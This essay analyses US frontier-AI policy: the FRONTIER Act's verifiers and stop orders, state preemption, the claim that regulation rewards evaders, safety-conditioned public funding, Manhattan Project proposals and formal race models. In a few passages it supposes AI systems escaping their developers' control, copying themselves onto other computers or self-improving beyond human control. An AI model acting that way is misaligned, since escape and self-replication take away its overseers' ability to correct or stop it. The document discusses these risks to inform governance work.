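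The bill would treat loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours. Fines would be capped at $1 million per violation for each day it continues, which is the minimum daily fine under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that disclosure lets rules tighten as evidence comes in.

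### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety work. Under the FRONTIER Act, every "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

The verifier would review the developer's plans, its conduct and the risks from internal use, with access to unredacted records and to staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will deal with any faults. Within another seven days, the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether this response is enough, which the developer would have to pass on to the government. If new information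 overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a fresh report.

Annual compliance audits, as in Illinois, would continue alongside this. The verifier would have the harder task of judging whether the developer's precautions are adequate, whatever the developer's own framework promises. In the June draft, one organisation would have both audited compliance and judged adequacy. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that this draft already built on the audit requirement in Illinois and called for audits twice a year.

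The bill treats precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and a one-in-ten chance of causing $2 trillion of damage (invented figures). The expected damage is $200 billion, so a verifier that simply compared the two would pass the model. Many people would not accept that gamble, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

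The bill does not itself require developers to follow a verifier's recommendations, although later regulations might. A developer that ignored them would mainly face publicity, because it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Who may order a stop

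The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect at once on a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it, and would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

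The order would also cover modified copies of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. It would also cover later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, unless it exempted them.

The power is wider than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. It defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. A Secretary could use that reading to stop a model that might eventually help someone build a weapon.

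A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30, with the burden of proof on the government. But the Secretary would be judging their own order, and courts could block it during the provisional stage only on constitutional grounds. A company earning $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue if a mistaken order halted all its sales for 45 days.

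Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises an early draft of a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared privately with members of Congress. The draft would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

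This protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, and the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. It also causes delay. Courts can hear urgent cases within a day or so, but the government would first have to gather technical evidence, most of which the developer holds, and the model would keep running in the meantime. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in making such orders hard to obtain. If a model were copying itself onto other computers, a provisional order with quick review by a court would be safer than either proposal.

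Both texts would make the Department of Commerce the only federal body that could start such a case. If the Secretary did not want to act, no other agency could bring a case on the same grounds.

### One federal law in place of the states'

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft would have displaced a wider set of state rules on how developers build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill has no expiry date.

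One national law would spare developers from filing several sets of similar forms, but that benefit looks fairly small at present because the state laws are so alike that DLA Piper (2026) describes them as an emerging de facto national standard. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, so some duplication could end without overriding state law.

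The drawback could be larger. Illinois added audits to California's template within a year, which is the kind of tightening that supporters of disclosure promise, but no state could have done so under the July text. The ban on state rules also has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rule months before the federal one began.

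The bill might also weaken protection for whistleblowers. It does not mention the state laws that protect them, so those laws may survive. But California protects people who report, among other things, a breach of its disclosure rules, and that protection would mean little if the state could no longer enforce the rules.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Politico then reported that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal minimum. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure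 and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

### Do developers write their own standards?

Critics object that a law like California's SB 53 lets each company set its own standards, and they are largely right about SB 53. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk, and it fines a company for breaking its plan rather than for writing a poor one. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to ten specific tests can be fined for skipping any of them, while a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to break.

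Publication limits the damage to some extent. A vague plan looks bad beside a rival's detailed one, and a company that weakens its plan has to give its reasons in public. Published plans may also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in a negligence case, since they show which precautions other developers find practical. Publication doesn't help much if all developers lower their standards together, which a race may encourage.

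Combining government minimum standards with outside verifiers is a better answer. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that Congress should not write detailed technical standards into law, because methods change too quickly. Licensed verifiers could judge whether each framework is adequate and update their methods as the science improves. Fathom, a group that backs the bill, adds that verifiers would compete under a single public standard, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

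Competition could also make verifiers more lenient, because developers choose their verifier and a strict one may lose customers. Bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by having Congress's audit office report on the market every year. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore mainly risk losing its licence, and the government might not discover the carelessness until after a disaster.

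It would be safer if the Under Secretary assigned verifiers and paid them from a fee on developers. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees for its register of large developers, so this would not be a big change. Even then, verifiers would lack an accepted test for loss of control, just as a licensing agency would.

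## The argument that rules reward those who evade them

Licences and disclosure rules slow only the developers who obey them. Critics think this defeats the rules' purpose, because careful developers fall behind and careless ones do more of the frontier research.

### Rival states

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, responds to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted the world to give up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis first argues that states that want military power won't give up this research on their own. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting within about 25 years. If the United States gave up the research, he argues, rogue states would have even more reason to pursue it.

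That leaves a treaty, which McGinnis thinks nobody could verify. Inspectors struggle to monitor even nuclear weapons, which require large facilities and relatively few technologies. There are many possible routes to advanced AI, and he says the research "can be done in a garage". Joy had also suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous work. McGinnis replies that many would refuse, that governments would overrule others, and that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. For similar reasons he doubts that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, who could make a lot of money by breaking it. He concludes that regulating AI research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth".

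This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the research is cheap and easy to hide. That was a fair description in 2010, but it no longer fits frontier training. Someone with few resources might still find a better algorithm. The conclusion also assumes that who owns a system matters more than whether anyone can control it. McGinnis calls the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown. If he is wrong, a system that escapes control would be no better for having been built in the United States rather than North Korea.

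The argument also depends on the rule being severe. McGinnis argues almost entirely against a ban, and he extends the argument to "heavy regulation" without saying how heavy. He doesn't show that making American companies publish safety plans would help North Korea. His best point against lighter rules is that the government doesn't know enough to write clear requirements for safe AI, which is partly why he prefers that it fund research.

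### Rivals who ignore the law

In their Brookings essay, Kaushal and Nolan worry more about developers than about states. They say regulation works best when a government can identify the firms involved and understand their work well enough to check it. They thought AI developers looked almost the same as any other technology company, which would make evasion easy. Compliance costs would then give evaders an advantage, which Kaushal and Nolan call "a very bad trade" if the first AI to surpass humans ends up dominating. They argue that a human-level system might quickly improve itself into one that nobody could restrain, so people may have only one chance to build it safely.

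The argument is much weaker if the first such system only gives its owner a few profitable months before others catch up. In that case, it shows only that honest firms carry a burden that cheats avoid, which is true of most laws. Restaurants that ignore hygiene rules also save money, and governments usually respond by sending more inspectors.

The essay also weakens its own premise that compliance slows developers down. Kaushal and Nolan recommend voluntary standards, which they think could save responsible teams time and argument by pointing them to a safe design. If so, a law requiring the same standards might not slow those teams much.

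Their separate reason for wanting AI breakthroughs soon is that a hostile AI would be less dangerous if it arrived before advanced nanotechnology or bioengineering tools. This is an argument against any delay, even one that every developer accepts, so it doesn't depend on evasion.

### The Trump administration's version

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critique of this line of thought, quotes many of its recent supporters. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the cancelled order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China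 would do the same". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it did not become law.

Trump held to this position in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he said he worried about losing the lead over China and that winning would itself help with the risks. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. On 14 September he wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* includes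 both posts.

He signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies later that month, but he still opposed binding limits. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

Sacks makes the usual evasion argument, that a rule would bind Americans and leave the Chinese free. Trump objects instead to slowing the leader at all. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax doesn't need an argument about evasion, because he would consider the rule a waste even if everyone obeyed it.

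Trump's claims about the lead also fit badly with his conclusion. On 26 September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). A country that is far ahead can spend two months on safety testing without losing its place. Trump could reply that the lead is large because there are no restrictions, but he would then need to show that the restrictions under discussion would slow the country enough to erase it.

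### The economic case against early rules

In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Qureshi (2024) warns that early and restrictive rules could stifle a technology that may greatly raise productivity. He also thinks that attempts to hold AI back would be "futile". Chips keep improving, and he cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in about four and a half. Eventually a graduate student could train a human-level system on a university's computers. Slowing down would then leave the United States less prepared for rivals with the same technology.

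Qureshi would rather develop and test models and learn from the results. This is compatible with a good deal of oversight, and he favours better evaluations and monitoring. He mainly objects to rules that restrict development before anyone has evidence of harm.

But Qureshi also expects the most powerful new models to cost far more than earlier ones, so that only the largest companies can afford them. He can imagine training runs costing $1 billion or even $1 trillion. If he is right, dangerous abilities will appear first in a few rich companies that any government can find, and will reach the graduate student years later. Rules for those companies could not stop the technology from spreading in the end, as Qureshi argues, but they could still help governments learn what is coming while there is time to prepare.

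### Three separate complaints

Opponents of regulation often conflate the complaints that rules reduce innovation, give China the lead, and drive risky work into secrecy.

The complaint that rules slow innovation applies even if everyone obeys them. If every developer waited six months for a licence, nobody would gain an unfair advantage, but patients might wait six months longer for a drug that AI helped to discover. The remedy is a less burdensome or better-designed rule.

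The complaint about China is that a Chinese company can work openly under Chinese law while an American company waits for an American licence. More inspectors in the United States would not change that. The possible remedies are an agreement with Beijing, limits on what China can buy, or American rules light enough that American companies keep their lead.

Only the complaint about hidden work is strictly about evasion. It is a stronger objection to licences than to disclosure rules, which are much easier to obey. None of these writers offers much evidence of how many developers would hide their work or move abroad.

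The complaints can also weaken each other. If evasion were as easy as Kaushal and Nolan feared, many developers would escape the burden of the rules, and less innovation would be lost than the economic case suggests. The rules could slow the whole American industry only if most developers obeyed them.

### Abiri's reply

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning without rules makes the country safer. He rejects all three claims. He mainly addresses the complaint about China and says little about hidden projects at home.

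Abiri gives direct evidence for his claim that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models, leaks, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

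These figures can understate the gap on harder work, because scores on old tests bunch together when the best models get close to full marks. The figures also stop in early 2025.

Short leads also help the other side, because a six-month delay would put an American company behind if it is only four months ahead. Abiri can answer that the Chinese lead would be short too, so losing first place would do little lasting harm. That is a good answer unless the first company to reach some level of ability can stop the rest from catching up. Kaushal and Nolan had this possibility in mind, and past benchmark scores can't rule it out.

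Abiri's claim that good rules need not slow developers rests mostly on analogy. He points to a British scheme that let financial firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. It cut the average authorisation time by 40 per cent, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, although investors may have preferred the better firms. He also cites a review of 58 studies of environmental rules and credits California's electric car mandate with helping to create Tesla. He introduces one survey as early data on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

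His drug example partly weakens his argument. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, which shows that a regulator with money and fixed deadlines can work faster. But 9.9 months could still be longer than the leads he describes.

The evidence on AI itself is thin and mixed. IBM reports that common standards for recording where data came from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 per cent. This is a company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't show what a law would do. China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, so Sacks was wrong to suggest that only Americans faced them. Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks. AI rules can therefore cause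 serious delay, though regulators can shorten it with practice. Abiri concedes that bad rules do real damage, citing American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri's claim about security relies largely on warnings and scenarios. He quotes experts who expect AI to make biological weapons easier to build, and he uses *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a foreign power steals an American model and both sides then hurry ahead with fewer precautions. He also cites real incidents, such as a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved share prices in May 2023. These are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't show that a country with stricter rules would be safer than one without them, because he doesn't compare the two. He draws reassurance about rules from biology, where scientists paused some genetic experiments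 in the 1970s and then resumed them under strict guidelines. Those scientists stopped voluntarily, so their example is weak evidence about developers who want to evade rules.

His strongest security point is about theft, and he has better evidence for it. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, and hackers stole internal details of OpenAI's work the same year. A developer that neglects security to save time may lose its work to the rival it was trying to beat. A rule that made every leading company protect its weights could therefore lengthen the American lead, even if it slowed the companies slightly.

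### When a rule becomes a bad trade

Kaushal and Nolan's trade can be put in numbers. Suppose that only the first superhuman system matters. Let x be the chance that a law-abiding developer builds it if there is no rule, and y the chance if there is one. Let u be the risk of catastrophe from that developer's system without the rule, r the risk with it, and e the risk if an evader gets there first. The rule lowers the total risk when

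y(e − r) > x(e − u).

With invented figures of x = 0.9, u = 0.3, r = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the total risk without the rule is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 32 per cent. If the rule cuts the law-abiding developer's chance of being first to 0.6, the total risk falls to 26 per cent, even though evaders win four times as often. The rule raises the total risk only if that chance drops below 0.45, half its original value.

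The evasion argument holds only if a rule helps evaders so much that the extra danger outweighs the safety gained when a law-abiding developer still wins. This is more likely if evaders are close behind, the rule delays law-abiding developers for a long time, and it does little to make them safer. Evaders also have to be much more dangerous than law-abiding developers would be without the rule. If a race already makes everyone equally careless, any rule that makes law-abiding developers safer lowers the total risk unless it stops them from ever being first.

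The bills in Congress differ greatly in how much of a developer's lead they could use up. The review in the American AI Security Act could last 60 days, but the developer could keep training its next model during that time, so a rival six months behind would probably still be behind afterwards. The Sanders-Casar pause stops the training itself and has no fixed end. If it lasted two years, it could use up any lead that Abiri describes. The evasion argument is a serious objection to that bill, provided that foreign or hidden projects could carry on at the frontier and that whoever got there first would keep control.

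## Public money with safety conditions

A government can pay independent developers to work in the open instead of punishing them for working alone. A developer that wants the money has to come forward and show its plans, so inspectors don't need to find it. The offer may also attract a foreign developer that the government could not fine.

Funding avoids the trade-off that worried Kaushal and Nolan, because a grant speeds up careful developers while a rule slows them down. In the invented example above, a rule that made the law-abiding developer safer but slower reduced the total risk from 32 to 26 per cent. Suppose a grant made that developer's system equally safe, cutting its risk from 0.3 to 0.1, and also raised the developer's chance of finishing first from 0.9 to 0.95. The total risk would fall to 12 per cent, provided that evaders did not take more risks in response.

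### Two early proposals

McGinnis wanted the United States to support "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He thought an advanced system was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare than hostile to it, and that programmers could correct this indifference by making the system weigh human values. Public support would give developers a reason to take this seriously. If friendly systems then kept a lead in computing power, they could help find ways to prevent harm from other systems.

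Since the government could not specify a friendly system, he preferred research grants like those the National Institutes of Health awards in medicine. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that seemed likely both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow only after it produced results.

Public money with safety conditions is a sensible way to fund research on a subject that nobody understands well, but a small programme would not deter many developers. It would mainly help researchers who already cared about safety, and would have little effect on a company competing for a huge market.

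In their Brookings essay, Kaushal and Nolan proposed much more funding for projects judged both "beneficial" and "safe", provided as cash, skilled people or previously classified technology. This support could go to basic research, work on controlling AI, or commercial products. They also insisted that the expected reward for good teams should far exceed what those teams give up by not doing something else.

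An award that merely covers the opportunity cost is too small because most applicants lose. Let V be the value of the award, K what a team gives up by accepting its conditions, A the cost of applying and g the chance of success. Applying pays when g(V − K) > A, or in other words when

V > K + A/g.

If K is $40 million, an application costs $1 million and one applicant in ten succeeds (invented figures), the award must be worth more than $50 million.

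K also varies greatly between teams. Suppose two other teams would give up $5 million and $500 million by accepting the conditions. An award of $60 million would attract the first team, which gives up little because it already works much as the conditions require. It would not attract the second, which may be the closest to a breakthrough. A funding programme can therefore attract many applicants and still fail to attract the developer that most needs oversight.

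### What a funded developer would have to do

When a company applies for public money to train a new model, someone has to judge whether its plan is safe, and few people are qualified to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would look for judges in independent safety organisations and among people who test defence technology, rather than choose them for their machine learning publications. She also wants the people who estimate risk to work separately from those who manage it. A funding agency needs the same separation, because officials who have promised Congress a breakthrough will be reluctant to find that their best grantee is dangerous.

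The company would publish its safety plan, its test results and any safety methods it developed. It would not have to publish the model's weights, because doing so could help someone misuse the model. It would tell other grantees about failures and near misses in confidence before telling the public, so that they could check their own systems. Every grantee would have the same duty, because otherwise the most honest one would only be giving information to its rivals.

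Compliance checks could take place at the same stages where Hastings-Woodhouse would require a government project to pause for a safety justification: before the main training run, after it, before the developer uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each stage the developer would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe enough, and would receive the next instalment of funding only if it passed the check.

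The timing of the payments affects how much the company has to lose. If the agency pays $50 million a quarter and the company could gain $120 million by breaking the conditions, the threat of losing the remaining payments deters it only while at least three are left. In the last six months the company would gain more by cheating, even if the agency was certain to catch it. Holding back $130 million until the end would solve this. The agency could also demand its money back, but a start-up may already have spent it.

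The conditions should cover all of the company's frontier work. If they cover only the funded model, the company can run that project safely and spend its own money on a reckless one. The American rules on human-subject research have a similar gap. But broader conditions raise K, because the company gives up more, so the government has to offer a larger award.

### Grants, computing power, contracts and prizes

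Cash is only one form of support, and each form gives the government a different hold over the developer.

| Support | When the government provides it | What it can withhold after a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before and during the work | Later instalments | Money already spent is hard to recover |
| Public computing power | During the work | Access, immediately | A company with enough chips of its own doesn't need it |
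| Procurement contract | Mostly on delivery | Payment and future orders | The government has to want the product |
| Prize | After success | The prize | No control over how the team works in the meantime |

Computing power is probably the best of these for enforcing safety conditions. The government can see how much a developer uses and can cut off access within minutes. It could also require the model's weights to stay in the public data centre until the model passed its tests, so that the developer could not take a half-finished model elsewhere.

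With a prize, the government pays only for success, but a good prize needs a measurable goal. McGinnis doubted that anyone could define one for friendly AI, or even for a step towards it. A narrower prize might work, such as one for software that finds faults the judges have planted in a model.

A badly chosen prize could make things worse. The economists Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which every team pays for its research but only the winner profits. If a team buys x units of research and its rival buys y, the team's chance of winning is

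a × x / (b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. Let c be the cost of one unit, as a share of the value of winning. The model assumes that each team maximises its chance of winning as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. Then only the team with the highest value of a/c − b enters, and that value is also the amount of research it buys.

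With invented figures of a = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 0.1, the team buys 2 units and has a 20 per cent chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). If there is also a second prize, worth 40 per cent of the first, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, and the team has up to a 50 per cent chance of winning it, the team can afford 4 units and its chance of building AGI rises to 27 per cent.

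Naudé and Dimitri accept that a second prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. They recommend it anyway because they expect the extra research to produce a better system. Nothing in the model supports that expectation, because the teams choose only how much research to pay for, not how much of it to devote to safety. A team could put the whole prize into reaching AGI faster.

They would also tax the winner according to how unfriendly its AGI is. The winner would pay a tax of 1 − f on its gain, where f is the AGI's friendliness score and a score of 1 is perfectly friendly. With the figures above, a team that expected to score 0.5 or less would not enter the race. But the government would need a way to measure friendliness, which McGinnis thought it lacked. Collecting the tax could also be difficult, because it would fall due after the winner had built what may be the most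 powerful technology in the world.

A grant to a chosen team does better in the same model. Suppose a careless rival has a strength of 2.5 and the careful team has a strength of 2, so only the rival enters. If the government provided computing power that cut the careful team's unit cost from 0.1 to 0.08, the team's strength would rise to 3 and it would enter instead of the rival. Real companies are unlikely to withdraw so readily, and the safety conditions would raise the careful team's costs again.

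Naudé and Dimitri emphasise procurement most. A government that buys an AI system can specify limits on it, such as reduced autonomy or no goals of its own. It can also bring firms together. Their example is the European Union's "innovation partnerships", in which public authorities and selected companies jointly develop a new product. They also propose that a coalition of governments lead the development of AGI. They argue that one successful project could benefit every country, so the world doesn't need several competing ones. They concede that this amounts to nationalising AGI.

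### A single public laboratory

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed an American version. The leading AI companies would join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. They could continue with low-risk products, but for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, they would disclose their plans in confidence and accept audits. They could do the riskiest training only in secure government data centres disconnected from outside networks.

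The laboratory would also train models too expensive for any company, including some its own staff thought might be dangerous. The aim was to learn what such models could do years before anyone could profitably build them. The essay accepts that this could accidentally produce an uncontrollable system, but argues that it is better to find out under controlled conditions.

The scheme goes well beyond attracting developers with money, because it would compel companies to take part. The essay criticises sweeping licensing rules, yet it would forbid high-risk training outside government facilities, a restriction that puts companies in much the same position as needing a licence.

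Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government that centralised AGI development could make it safer, without taking a position on whether it should centralise. Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to forbid a training run. A project would need the approval of a supermajority of the board to pass each safety stage. The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice.

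She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Letting any of the technical staff halt a run makes sabotage easier, but she accepts this because a dangerous model might leave little time for a meeting. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to an independent panel. Someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

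The hardest part of Hastings-Woodhouse's design is the safety case. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for AI systems much more advanced than today's. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, and that its leaders should be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly.

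An international laboratory raises further questions, such as which country houses the computers and whether one member can stop a training run the others want. The most important question is which countries belong. A laboratory run by the United States and its allies would leave China with a reason to build its own. Including China would remove the main rival, but members would have to share the technology they most want to keep from each other.

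### The Manhattan Project dispute

A state project may race harder than the companies did. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The 2023 essay had used the same name for a project meant to end the race between American companies.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the recommendation a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research. It could then improve itself faster than anyone could learn to control it, so the country that built it would gain no power from it. He would rather the government supported "Tool AI" for particular jobs in science, industry, health care and defence. Kaushal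 and Nolan had once suggested that his institute might help choose which teams a new Manhattan Project should fund.

Tegmark overstates the agreement among experts when he says they see no way to control such a system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more careful argument and takes no view on how likely loss of control is. It assumes, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The project's size would make it hard to hide. A decisive advantage would also require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage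 over their fellow citizens.

They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected the other to. Their illustration gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the argument to work, a country that races alone must get 2 and the one it leaves behind 0. If π is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is better when

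10π > 2π + (1 − π),

which is true whenever π is above 11 per cent. On these figures, a treaty could work even if its inspectors missed a good deal.

The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2 points. If it were worth 9, a country would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too, and above 10 it would race even if it were certain that the rival would not. A president who believed that American scientists could control the system might well value a lone victory that highly. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States goes ahead despite putting the risk of disaster from its own project at 10 per cent, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system if America doesn't and considers that outcome just as bad.

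Their argument is against a race for military superiority, not against all public funding. A grant for testing methods threatens nobody. But if a secret government laboratory were training the world's most powerful models, Beijing would struggle to tell whether its purpose was safety or conquest, because the secrecy that protects the weights from theft also prevents the laboratory from showing that it is harmless.

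A project's name and stated purpose are therefore poor guides to whether it is led by safety or by the race. A better test is what would happen if the safety board refused a training run and intelligence officers then reported that China was six months ahead. The refusal would stand in a safety-led project until the evidence on safety changed, whereas in a race-led project the president would overrule the board or would never have given it the power to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who track rivals from those who build the system, so that the builders could not exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. She notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

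A safety-led project would also treat a well-supported decision to stop as a success. The 2023 essay meets this criterion, since it says the project might supply the evidence for shutting everything down. It is weaker on who would make that decision.

The Trump administration has so far described its own efforts as a race. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* reports that the force, announced on 4 October 2026, will coordinate federal work to maintain American dominance. The force, which is not a laboratory, is led by four government officials and reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it is very different from a board that could tell a president to stop.

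### What a sufficient reward would cost

The 2023 essay called the cost of its project "pocket change" for the American government. It put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars and of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so several billion dollars would have paid for a much larger model. But private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to Abiri's figures, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, had a budget of about $9 billion that year for all the sciences it supports. Private spending has grown considerably since.

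A grant only has to match what a company gains by avoiding the safety conditions, not everything it spends. If avoiding them is worth 5 per cent of revenue to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the gain is $1 billion a year. Attracting five such companies would then cost at least $5 billion a year, more than half of the Foundation's 2024 budget. If a tight race raised the value to 25 per cent, the cost would be $25 billion a year, roughly that of a Manhattan Project every year. Start-ups and universities are far cheaper to attract, since $10 million of computing time may decide whether they can do the work at all.

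The government would do better to offer the largest companies things that money can't easily buy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. A company that fears theft might accept strict conditions in return for that help. But if the company broke those conditions, the government could not withdraw its protection as easily as it could land, contracts or computing time, because a stolen model would endanger everyone.

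## Do rules weaken the incentive to race?

Supporters of licensing expect that if a rule binds every developer, careful ones will no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. Whether this would happen depends on how rivals respond to each other, which researchers have studied with formal models. An early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The conclusions of these models come from assumptions rather than observations of AI companies, and changing one assumption can reverse a conclusion.

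### Careful and careless teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing for a large prize over many rounds of development. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or ignores them and moves at a higher speed, s. The teams also split a small income each round in proportion to their speeds.

A careless team faces two risks. A disaster may wipe out everything the team has earned, with probability R if it was careless in every round and a lower probability if it was careless in only some. Inspectors may also catch the team in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

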